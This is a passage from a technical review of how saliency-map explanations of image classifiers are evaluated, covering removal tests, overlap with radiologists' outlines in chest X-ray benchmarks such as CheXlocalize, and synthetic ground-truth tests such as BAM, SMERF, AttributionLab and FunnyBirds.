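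The difference matters because fur may be good evidence for "dog" but useless for telling two breeds apart. Elisha and colleagues generally answer a contrastive question by applying a method to the difference between two scores, $f_A - f_B$, instead of to $f_A$. For a group of classes, they add up the classes' scores.

They then scored each method on four questions of this kind, across four networks and three datasets, by blacking out 10% to 90% of the image in the order given by the method's map. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and higher scores are better. Iterated integrated attributions, which three of the paper's four authors had helped develop, extends integrated gradients to the network's inner layers. Score-CAM is similar to Grad-CAM but uses no gradients.

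| Method | Why A and not B? | Why A and not others in its group? | Why this group? | Why this group and not that one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated integrated attributions | 25.1 | 5.4 | 46.2 | 36.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.6 | 4.5 | 42.6 | 32.5 |
| Score-CAM | 22.1 | 4.4 | 41.7 | 31.6 |
| SHAP | 15.9 | 3.3 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.5 | 2.7 | 27.6 | 23.5 |

When all the methods were used to answer the same question, the best scored nearly twice as high as the worst. This suggests that the methods don't disagree only because each is normally used to answer a different question. Elisha and colleagues tested the same five methods on both convolutional networks and a different set on both transformers. Within each set, the methods ranked in the same order for every question, network and dataset, except that Grad-CAM and Score-CAM swapped places once.

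This is evidence against the second interpretation, but the test has weaknesses. All four scores black out pixels, so a bias towards certain shapes of map would affect every column alike. Elisha and colleagues report similar trends with blur and noise, which makes this less likely. The score in the first column has a further problem:

$$\text{CCS} = \text{area under the curve of } f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)$$

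Here $A$ is the predicted class, $B$ is its closest rival in the same group, and $x_\alpha$ is the image after removing the fraction $\alpha$ of pixels that most favour $B$ over $A$. Because $f_A$ starts higher than $f_B$, a map that marked only empty background could also score well, since removing those pixels would leave the gap wide.

The test also leaves open what "important" means, since it fixes only which classes are compared. Even when all methods explain $f_A - f_B$, Grad-CAM weights filter responses, while integrated gradients divides up the change from a baseline. The baseline defines what the image is compared with, so changing it changes the question. In Kavak and Wachinger's results, replacing the black baseline with a single noise image improved the deletion score of integrated gradients from 0.264 to 0.127 for the same network and class.

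Some failures do not depend on how the question is understood. For example, guided backpropagation cannot explain why a network chose one class over another, because its maps hardly change with the class.

Two studies can also obtain opposite results with the same score, so differences in what the scores measure cannot explain every disagreement. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Elisha and colleagues report deletion scores, where lower is better, of 14.73 for Grad-CAM and 18.45 for integrated gradients. Kowsar and colleagues report 0.165 for Grad-CAM and 0.055 for integrated gradients, which puts integrated gradients ahead by a wide margin. The results presumably differ because of details such as the size of the removal steps, the choice of images or the settings of the methods.

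## Comparing maps with regions that people have marked

Researchers can also compare a saliency map with a region that a person has marked, such as a radiologist's outline of a tumour. This needs no altered images, and every method is scored against the same marked regions. But the comparison measures plausibility, and it measures faithfulness only if the model relies on the region the person marked.

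### Hits, energy and overlap

In the pointing game, a map $M$ scores a hit if its highest value lies inside the marked region $A$. The hit rate is the share of hits among $N$ images:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_p M_i(p) \in A_i\big]$$

Only the map's peak affects the score, whatever the rest of the map looks like. Some researchers relax the rule for tiny targets. *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* also reports a version that accepts a peak within 15 pixels of a lesion, because the smallest lesions in its eye photographs are typically 2.5 pixels wide.

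The energy-based pointing game uses the whole map. It is the share of the total importance that falls inside the marked region. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, divide it by the region's share of the image area and call the result lift:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{p \in A} M(p)}{\sum_{p} M(p)}, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{E}{|A| / |\text{image}|}$$

A map that spreads its importance evenly has a lift of 1.

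Intersection over union (IoU) compares two regions, so the tester first has to turn the heatmap into one. If $B$ is the set of pixels above a threshold, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap A|}{|B \cup A|}$$

The overlap score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the regions do not overlap. Common thresholds for turning a map into a region are half the map's maximum and the value chosen by Otsu's method, which best separates the pixels into a high and a low group. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) instead tunes a threshold for each disease on X-rays where radiologists have outlined the relevant regions.

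Suppose an image has 100 cells and a lesion covers 10 of them. A map gives 1.0 to one lesion cell, 0.8 to three others, 0.6 to 16 cells outside the lesion and 0 to the rest. The peak is in the lesion, so the map counts as a hit. Its energy score is $3.4/13 = 0.26$, a lift of 2.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the map marks 20 cells, of which four are in the lesion, and the IoU is $4/(20+10-4) = 0.15$. With a threshold of 0.7, only the four lesion cells remain and the IoU rises to $4/10 = 0.40$.

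The same gap between hits and overlap occurs in practice. *LENS*, a mammography model with a built-in lesion map, had a hit rate of 73.1% on 193 images but an IoU of only 0.245.

### The CheXlocalize benchmark

Saporta and colleagues released CheXlocalize, a set of outlined chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, in 2022. Its test set contains 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined ten findings to provide the reference:

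- airspace opacity
- atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue)
- cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart)
- consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material)
- edema (fluid in the lungs)
- enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened central chest)
- lung lesion
- pleural effusion (fluid around the lung)
- pneumothorax (air around the lung)
- support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers

Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their scores against the reference form the human benchmark.

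The CheXlocalize team tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion. They ran the first three on DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4, and the other four on DenseNet-121 only. For each network they averaged the maps from 30 saved versions, then thresholded the result with Otsu's method. The main comparison covered only X-rays in which the finding was present, so false alarms by the classifier did not count against the maps.

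Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. On average, Grad-CAM's IoU was 24.0% below the human benchmark and its hit rate 29.4% below. The results differed greatly between findings:

- **Lung lesions** had the largest gap, with an IoU 76.2% below the radiologists' and a hit rate 65.9% below.
- **Support devices** had a hit rate of 0.355, against more than 0.9 for the radiologists, and an IoU of 0.163. Yet the network recognised them very well, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.
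- **Atelectasis and consolidation** were the two findings on which Grad-CAM had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists. For consolidation, it was 128.1% higher.

Grad-CAM's IoU was significantly lower than the radiologists' on five findings, and its hit rate was significantly lower on seven. Its hit rate was not significantly higher on any finding.

The result for consolidation probably reflects how IoU works more than how well Grad-CAM localizes. Radiologists differ in where they draw a boundary, and their highest average IoU was only 0.720, for cardiomegaly. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured both sets of outlines and found that the benchmark group's were typically 68% as large as the reference outlines. An outline of that size can't have an IoU above 0.68, even if it lies entirely inside the reference, so a larger but less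 precise region can sometimes score higher.

The team also examined which properties of a finding made localisation worse. They scaled each property from 0 to 1 and fitted a separate line for each. On these lines, the IoU rose by 0.566 from the smallest findings to the largest, fell by 0.425 from the most compact to the most elongated, and fell by 0.256 from the most rectangular to the least. The number of separate areas had no clear effect. The researchers suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse grid is partly to blame. When 14 × 14 cells are stretched over an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is about 143 pixels wide, far wider than a catheter.

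Maps also matched the outlines better when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings. Part of this correlation comes from the procedure, because the researchers blanked the map, which set its IoU to zero, whenever the predicted probability was below a cut-off.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports similar results for networks trained on X-rays from another hospital. On 520 CheXlocalize findings, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for the transformer ViT-B/16, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. With DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM's hit rate ranged from 0.964 for cardiomegaly at the training hospital to 0.053 for pleural thickening at two hospitals in Hanoi.

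### Saliency-Bench

*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to eight datasets. It tested six methods on ResNet-18 and VGG-19, as well as the attention maps of ViT-B/16. The table gives IoU and hit rate for three of the methods on ResNet-18.

| Task | Grad-CAM, IoU | Grad-CAM, hit rate | Integrated gradients, IoU | Integrated gradients, hit rate | RISE, IoU | RISE, hit rate |
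|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Nature or city | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Lung nodule | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Pancreatic tumour | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Banned item in luggage | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Pet breed | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Human action | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
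| Object class | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

No method is best throughout, and the method with the higher IoU often has the lower hit rate. For scenes of nature or cities, integrated gradients has a much higher IoU than Grad-CAM but a much lower hit rate. The scores also correlate only weakly for most methods. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-18, the correlation is 0.37 between IoU and hit rate, and 0.28 between IoU and the insertion score. Agreement with a person's marking therefore poorly predicts how a map will do in a removal test.

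Some of the results need caution. Zhang and colleagues write that Grad-CAM tends to do better than the other methods on the two medical datasets, but in their table it has the lowest IoU of the six methods on both. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report a hit rate of 89% for Grad-CAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, the collection that the object images come from, compared with 22% in Saliency-Bench. They used a different network and counted hits inside boxes instead of exact outlines, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap.

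The marked regions are also a debatable standard for judging maps. For images of pets, actions and objects, Zhang and colleagues used the subject's outline in place of a human explanation, but a network may rely on the background.

### Two causes of a low score

A map can miss the marked region because the attribution method is wrong or because the model uses something else. The CheXlocalize team illustrate this by pairing a good or bad model with a good or bad method. Three of the four combinations produce poor localisation. In one, a good method exposes a model that relies on the wrong evidence, which is what saliency maps are meant for. In another, which the researchers call a nightmare, people reject a sound model because of a faulty map. A poor localisation score alone doesn't show which combination produced it.

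Brain scans may offer an example of a faithful map with a low score. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues trained a network that classified tumours with 97.9% accuracy. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the tumour in 46.9% of meningiomas but only 9.4% of gliomas, although the two types cover a similar share of the image. Meningiomas have sharp borders, while gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling around them. The network may use this swelling, which lies outside the radiologist's outline. That would explain the gap, but the researchers did not test it.

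The cause is clearer for pituitary tumours, which occupy 1.4% of the image on average. That is less than one cell of the 8 × 8 grid on which Grad-CAM computed its map, and no choice of weights can locate a tumour within a single cell. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 1.3%, about what random pointing would achieve. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues combined this grid with a finer 30 × 30 one in their own method and raised the hit rate to 27.7%.

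Comparing methods can also help show whether a low score comes from the method or the model. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, LIME and SHAP broadly agreed on how strongly the transformer's evidence was concentrated in the chest, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.62. Grad-CAM's correlations with them were only 0.08 to 0.22, which suggests that its low hit rate on the transformer was at least partly due to the method. The model can also affect the score. In *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, the overlap with experts' regions varied substantially between five training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. Synthetic images can remove much of this ambiguity because their makers control which features predict the answer.

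### High scores from size and position

The hit rate of random pointing equals the marked region's share of the image. In the eye photographs, that share was 0.09% for the smallest type of lesion and 1.62% for all types together. In the VOC photographs, the marked boxes cover 44.4% of the image on average, so Grad-CAM's hit rate of 89% is twice the chance level. Its hit rate of 19.9% on brain tumours is about six times the chance level.

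Large targets also distort IoU. A map that marked every pixel of the VOC photographs would have an average IoU of 0.444, because the boxes cover 44.4% of the image on average. The best of the ten methods that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared, Grad-CAM++, scored lower, at 0.428. Their own maps, which were more concentrated, scored 0.261 despite having a higher lift.

Many targets also lie in predictable places. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) asked language models that accept images to name the grid square where a given finding was most prominent. For cardiomegaly, GPT-4 consistently chose squares near the centre and was right 89.1% of the time. GPT-5, whose answers varied more from image to image, scored 72.0%. Over nine findings, GPT-5 did better, with 49.7% against 39.1% for GPT-4. Grad-CAM scored 59.9%, radiologists 80.1% and random choice 11.9%.

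To control for position, Qiu used a standard check from research on everyday photographs. For each map, Qiu drew a box around the largest area above the threshold and counted it as correct if its IoU with the radiologist's box was at least 0.1. The control was a box of the same size, either shifted, placed at random or fixed at the centre, whichever scored best for that finding. The table gives results for DenseNet-121 on 984 marked boxes from ChestX-ray14, an X-ray collection from the US National Institutes of Health. CAM is the predecessor of Grad-CAM, and PACE is Qiu's own method. The last column gives the rank correlation with an occlusion map of the same network.

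| Map | Boxes found | Found by best control | Findings on which the map beat the control | Correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 48.4% | 37.1% | 2 of 7 | 0.223 |
| Grad-CAM | 53.3% | 36.3% | 4 of 7 | 0.205 |
| PACE | 59.8% | 32.5% | 6 of 7 | 0.154 |

Much of each score can therefore come from a box placed without regard to the area the map highlights. Qiu left cardiomegaly out of the counts of findings because a fixed box can find every enlarged heart. The counts are conservative, since a map had to beat the control significantly in all three training runs. On CheXlocalize, radiologists' boxes beat the control on four to seven of the seven or eight findings tested, depending on the rules, while CAM and Grad-CAM beat it on two or three.

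The threshold also affected the results. When Qiu raised CAM's threshold from 50% to 75% of the map's range, the typical box shrank from 5.9 to 1.45 times the size of the radiologist's. The share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 rose from 53% to 59%, but the share with at least 0.5 fell from 14% to 6%. A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless the threshold is reported with it.

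### When plausibility is taken for faithfulness

Some papers present overlap with an expert's outline as evidence that an explanation is reliable. *ReViT-RF*, a system for lung tumours, uses IoU and the pointing game "to quantitatively assess the reliability of the Grad-CAM explanations". These scores can show that the heatmap covers the tumour, but not that the classifier relied on it.

PACE multiplies the classifier's CAM by a second map, which marks patches that look unusual compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. The second map comes from a separate network that never saw a disease label, and it adds information that the classifier did not have. Adding it improved agreement with radiologists but reduced agreement with the occlusion map. Qiu calls the result "a localizer, not an explanation of the model". The gain in localisation depends on how the box is drawn, and PACE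 did worse than both other methods under two alternative rules.

A plausible map is also weak evidence that a prediction is correct. Chapagai and colleagues calculated the lift of each Grad-CAM map with the whole chest as the marked region, then tested whether the lift separated correct positive predictions from false ones. For DenseNet-121, the AUROC was 0.484 at the training hospital, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The model's confidence was better at all three sites, at 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685. Adding the lift to a detector based on confidence improved it by at most 0.011 at any site, probably because a confident false positive also rests on strong evidence, which usually lies in the chest too.

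*LENS* reported a hit rate of 86.5% for correct predictions and 36.5% for incorrect ones, which seems to contradict this. But it measured hits by comparing the maps' peaks with boxes that radiologists had drawn around the lesions, and no such box exists for a new patient. A radiologist would have to find the lesion to draw one, so the map would no longer be needed for that.

### Maps as lesion finders

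Some users want to know where to look, and a heatmap can show them without the costly outlines needed to train a detector. Gosai and colleagues note that regulators put software that locates findings in a separate category from software that classifies them. For software that locates findings, agreement with a radiologist's outline is the right measure, and it doesn't matter whether the map is faithful to the classifier.

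*From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) evaluates a Thai chest X-ray system in this way. On 4,549 annotated cases, its heatmaps located 77.9% of lesions at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with 0.58 false marks per image. The detection rate was 89.2% for lung opacity and 63.6% for pneumothorax, which is often a thin strip at the edge of the lung. Qiu's Grad-CAM boxes reached the same IoU for only 12% of the marked boxes in ChestX-ray14, but the two studies used different models, images and annotations.

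Newer methods can improve on Grad-CAM and still be imprecise. *DD-CAM* (2026), which searches for a minimal set of feature maps that preserves the prediction, had an IoU of 0.263 on ChestX-ray14. That was 4.4 times Grad-CAM's, which implies a Grad-CAM score of about 0.06. DD-CAM's precision was 0.307, so roughly 70% of the area it marked lay outside the radiologists' regions. Tests with clinicians are needed to show whether such marks help them make better decisions.

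### How drawing style affects judgement

People who compare a map with an object by eye are judging one picture of the map, and the same values can look very different when displayed in another way. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, divided 90 participants into three groups that saw Grad-CAM maps as coloured heatmaps, contour lines or plain masks. In each of 60 trials, a participant saw nine versions of one map and selected those that captured the object well. The versions differed in display settings, such as the range of values the colours covered or the threshold of the mask.

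Participants accepted an average of 3.6 of the nine versions when maps covered too much and 2.4 when they covered too little. For maps that covered too much, the average was 4.2 with contours, 3.9 with heatmaps and 2.6 with masks. Viewers of heatmaps and contours could apparently discount the fainter areas, which a mask shows at full strength. Responses also varied considerably between maps with similar IoU. Since IoU is calculated from a mask, it can't reflect the shading that led people to accept a heatmap.

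## Tests in which the right answer is known by design

A poor saliency map can be the fault of the method or the model, and researchers can tell which only if they already know what features the model uses. They therefore create images whose contents they control, train or construct a network for those images, and compare the network's saliency maps with the ground truth, meaning the features it is known to use. The reliability of the test depends on how strong the evidence is that the network uses the features the researchers intended.

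### Objects pasted onto scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted cut-out objects, such as dogs and backpacks, onto photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their dataset, BAM, has 1,000 images for each pairing of ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. To check which part of the image each network used, they removed either the scene or the object and measured accuracy again.

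| Test images | Network that names the object | Network that names the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Object on its scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Each network fails when the element it was trained to classify is removed, and does slightly better when the other element is removed. A faithful method should therefore give the object's pixels more importance for the object network than for the scene network. The main BAM score is this difference, averaged over images. Computing it does not require deciding how much importance the object should get, and a method cannot raise its score by giving every pixel a low number. Grad-CAM had the largest difference among the saliency methods. Maps from guided backpropagation differed little between the two networks, just as they changed little when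 Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights.

In a finer version of the test, Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks, adding a dog to every image of one scene for the first network, of two scenes for the second, and so on up to all ten. When only the bamboo forests contained dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every scene contained dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. The change between these extremes was abrupt. Removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when up to six scenes contained dogs, but by at most 2 points when seven or more did. The importance that Grad-CAM gave the dog closely followed the loss of accuracy.

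Two other scores count false alarms. One checks whether a saliency map for the scene network gives a pasted object less importance than the scenery it covers. The other uses a dog whose pixels the researchers adjusted until adding it barely changed a network's output. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on both. In over 80% of images, most of the other methods gave the region much more importance once it contained this dog. Integrated gradients and gradient × input are prone to this because they multiply by the pixel values. However, the plain gradient scored low on the comparison between the two networks, so a method can produce few false alarms and still respond weakly to features that matter.

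### A planted clue and scrambled labels

BAM shows only which of two features matters more. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) try to make one feature indispensable. In a task with two classes, they first keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A network that uses only the original picture then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, so with $r = 0.5$ it can only guess. They then add a clue, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is one particular class.

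Researchers trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, each with one of five clues: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue. Seventy classified more than 95% of the test images correctly. The probability of guessing that well on 200 test images is less than 1 in $10^{43}$, so these networks must have used the clue.

The score is the share of a map's total importance, ignoring signs, that falls in the region where the clue can appear. Zhou and colleagues count this region even in images without the clue, because a missing watermark is good evidence for the other class. Since nothing else predicts the label, the share should be close to 100%. SHAP did best of the five methods, with an average of 69%. The regions covered 40% of the image on average, so SHAP's lift was only about 1.7. The methods often placed more importance in the region when the watermark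 was present than when it was absent, so maps can mislead people about the reason for a negative prediction.

Further experiments tested whether the maps responded to changes in the clue. As training raised a network's accuracy, the network had to rely more on the clue, but only SHAP's maps of watermarked data consistently showed this increase. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, which limits its value because people most need help with clues they would overlook.

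When $r$ is above 0.5, the original picture also predicts the label and deserves part of the credit. The Shapley rule gives a minimum for the clue's share. For a perfect network, the clue alone raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1. Added to the original picture, it raises accuracy from at most $r$ to 1. The clue's share of the total gain of 0.5 is therefore at least

$$\frac{\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5) + (1-r)\big]}{0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

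With $r = 0.7$, the clue should get at least 80%. SHAP and the plain gradient followed this pattern only for watermarks, and the gradient did so only in images that contained one. SHAP's failure on the other clues is weaker evidence than it seems, because SHAP divides up the output for one image, while the calculation behind the 80% figure divides up accuracy over many images.

### From one clue to several

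A network may also combine several objects, for example by looking for a player and a glove to recognise a baseball bat. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built a benchmark called SMERF to vary how many objects matter. Its images are 64 × 64 pixels, with up to three white objects at random places on black: the letter A or B, a 10 × 10 box and a 4 × 4 box. They trained networks on seven rules. Two of the rules depend on one object, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present". The other five depend on several, as in this example:

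- If both boxes are present, answer 1.
- If only the large box is present, answer 0.
- If there is no large box, answer 0 for A and 1 for B.

To confirm that the networks had learned the rules, Kim and colleagues tested them on new images of every combination of objects. The lowest accuracy for any combination was 90%, and accuracy for most was at or near 100%. They then measured the share of each map's importance that fell on the relevant objects, and counted a share above 0.5 as a success.

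| Method | One relevant object, on average | Several relevant objects, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT | Above 0.5 | Barely at 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM, a fast version of SHAP | Above 0.5 | A larger fall |

Averages hide failures on particular combinations. With the simple rules, one version of DeepLIFT succeeded on every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. With the complex rules, only a version of LRP did, and only for one rule, which depended on whether both boxes were present. Under the rule listed above, 13 of 15 methods and baselines did worst on images with the large box and the letter B. Most of them gave more importance to the letter, which doesn't affect the answer when the large box is present. Performance also declined from simple to complex rules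 with two larger networks and with adversarial training.

A map with a share below 0.5 can still be useful. The large box covers 2.4% of the image, so a share of 0.45 would be about 18 times the chance level. More seriously, integrated gradients highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so someone looking at its maps could not tell which rule the network had learned.

The black background also favours integrated gradients with a black baseline and gradient × input, because both give black pixels no importance, while the plain gradient can give them some. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results were far below 0.5, even with the simple rules. Some of their intended answers are debatable. When only the large box is present, the answer 0 also depends on the small one being absent, but the ground truth includes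 only the large box.

### Weights set by hand

Testing every combination of objects shows which objects a network needs, but not which of their pixels. High overall accuracy shows even less, because a network can classify every image correctly without using every planted feature. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, each with one shape in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did when only the edge shapes remained, but its accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing, when only the central shapes remained. A test that counted both shapes as ground truth would have penalised a faithful map for leaving out the central one. The experiment used only two training images, so it cannot show how common this is.

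Zhou and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by making the original picture useless to the network. Even so, the network may rely on only one letter of the watermark, so their test can fairly penalize a map for highlighting pixels outside the planted region, but not for leaving parts of that region unhighlighted.

Zhang and colleagues remove the uncertainty by choosing the network's weights themselves. Their network counts the pixels of several preset colours and names the most common one. It has to recognise exact whole numbers, which it can do with ReLUs alone:

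$$I_{>i}(x) = \max\big(0,\; \max(0, x-i) - \max(0, x-i-1)\big), \qquad I_N(x) = \max\big(0,\; I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

For whole numbers, $I_{>i}(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $I_N(x)$ is 1 only if $x = N$. A pixel with red, green and blue values $(r, g, b)$ matches the colour $(R, G, B)$ if

$$C(r,g,b) = \max\big(0,\; I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

equals 1. Further layers add up the matches for each colour. Every pixel in a coloured patch changes a count by one, so all of them are relevant and equally important. After softmax, pixels of other preset colours count against the chosen one.

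The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, and must be at least 0.5. Precision ($P$) is the share of the map's importance that falls on relevant pixels, and recall ($R$) is the degree to which the map covers those pixels.

| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | Black baseline | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | True background colour as baseline | Pass |
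| LIME | Superpixels from the Felzenszwalb algorithm | Fail |
| LIME | Superpixels from Quick-Shift | Pass, but below 0.6 |
| LIME | Superpixels from SAM, a large segmentation model | Pass, and above 0.6 |
| Fast version of SHAP | Evidence for and against combined | Pass |
| Fast version of SHAP | Evidence for and against judged separately | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Evidence for the class only, blurred ground truth | Pass |

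The true background is a very dark grey (20 out of 255 in each colour channel), and whether integrated gradients passes depends on this small difference from black. When the baseline is set to the true background colour, the method can assign no importance to the background, but an ordinary photograph has no such true baseline.

Researchers can also use the same network to check the removal tests described earlier, because they know the correct ranking of the methods. Zhang and colleagues built one version of the network that ignores unfamiliar colours and another that responds to them unpredictably, as a trained network might to an out-of-distribution image. They then correlated the ranking from each removal score with the ground-truth ranking. Sensitivity-N works like μ-fidelity, but on random sets of $N$ pixels.

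| Removal score | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network responds unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With unpredictable responses, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the correct ranking. Even without such responses, the insertion and deletion rankings agreed only moderately with the correct one.

The design that makes the ground truth certain also makes the test less realistic. The detector no longer recognises a colour if one of the pixel's colour values changes by a single level, and trained networks are rarely so abrupt. A failure in AttributionLab shows that a method with those settings does not work on every network, but it does not predict how well the method will work on a trained one.

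### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) used a trained network and made the removal of features realistic. They designed a set of beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings that can form 2,592 birds, and chose 50 as species. A program draws each picture, so it can redraw a bird without its beak and leave no hole. The 50,000 training images include incomplete birds, each labelled with every species that its remaining parts allow. The network has therefore learned to handle the images used in the test.

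The true importance of a part is the fall in the class score when the program leaves it out. A map's value for the part is usually the total importance inside its outline. The correctness score compares the two rankings of the five parts:

$$\text{SD} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

where $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation for image $n$. Suppose the true order is beak, wings, tail, feet, eyes, and a map gives tail, beak, wings, feet, eyes. The ranks of the first three parts are off by 1, 1 and 2, so $\rho = 1 - 6(1+1+4)/(5 \times 24) = 0.7$ and the score is 0.85. A random order scores 0.5 on average, so a score of 0.6 would be close to chance.

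Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Besides correctness, they scored whether the marked parts are enough to produce the prediction and whether maps for different classes mark different parts. Every method was weak on correctness. The methods tended to find the important parts but could not reliably rank them by importance. Integrated gradients had the best overall average among the methods they applied to all three main networks, although some rankings changed between networks. Grad-CAM and RISE, whose maps are coarse, often missed small parts. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) test their own saliency method on the same benchmark.

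The ground truth may cause some of the poor correctness. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible birds are species, so the network may be able to identify a bird from either its beak or its tail. Removing either one would then change little, as in the two-pixel function, so both would count as unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their ground truth assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. Adding up importance inside each outline also favours large parts, since a map that covers the whole bird evenly ranks the parts by size. The test has only one number per part, so it cannot show whether the network uses the whole beak or only its tip.

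### Silhouettes and shapes in a crowd

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, turned the same birds into white silhouettes on black. Without colour, 47 species remained distinguishable, and their ResNet-50 recognised them with an $F_1$ score of 0.89. To compute the ground truth, they erased each part and assigned the resulting drop in the output to every pixel in that part.

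They used three scores. Similarity is the sum of $\min(e_j, g_j)$ over all pixels, where $e$ is the map and $g$ is the ground truth. A perfect match scores 1. AUC measures how well the map separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, and chance level is 0.5. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the distribution of importance in the map differs from that in the ground truth.

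| Method | Similarity (higher is better) | AUC (higher is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

LIME has the worst similarity but the best result on the other two scores. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME's superpixels separate the bird from the background, which raises the AUC, but do not divide importance correctly among the parts. They attribute the gradient methods' chance-level AUC to a tendency to mark the centre of the image. This explanation fits integrated gradients poorly, because its maps leave the black background blank.

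The averages are also a poor guide to how well a method does on a single image. The standard deviation of similarity for integrated gradients is 0.430, close to 0.49, the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. The method must therefore have matched the ground truth closely on some images and hardly at all on many others. The published standard deviation of 1.210 for Kernel SHAP is impossible on this scale and identical to the figure for its KL divergence, so it is probably a copying error.

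Giving every pixel of a FunnyBirds part the same importance biases the similarity score against maps that highlight only some of those pixels. Suppose only one part matters and it has 100 pixels, each assigned a true importance of 0.01. If the network uses only 10 of them, a map that puts all its importance on those 10 is exactly right, but its similarity is only $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$. Low similarity scores on the silhouettes are therefore weak evidence against methods that mark individual pixels.

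The choice of ground truth can also determine which method scores best. In a companion test on tables with three columns of numbers, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined importance as the change in output when a value falls by one hundredth of its range. This is almost the definition of a gradient, and the plain gradient reached a similarity of 0.980 to this ground truth, compared with 0.642 for integrated gradients.

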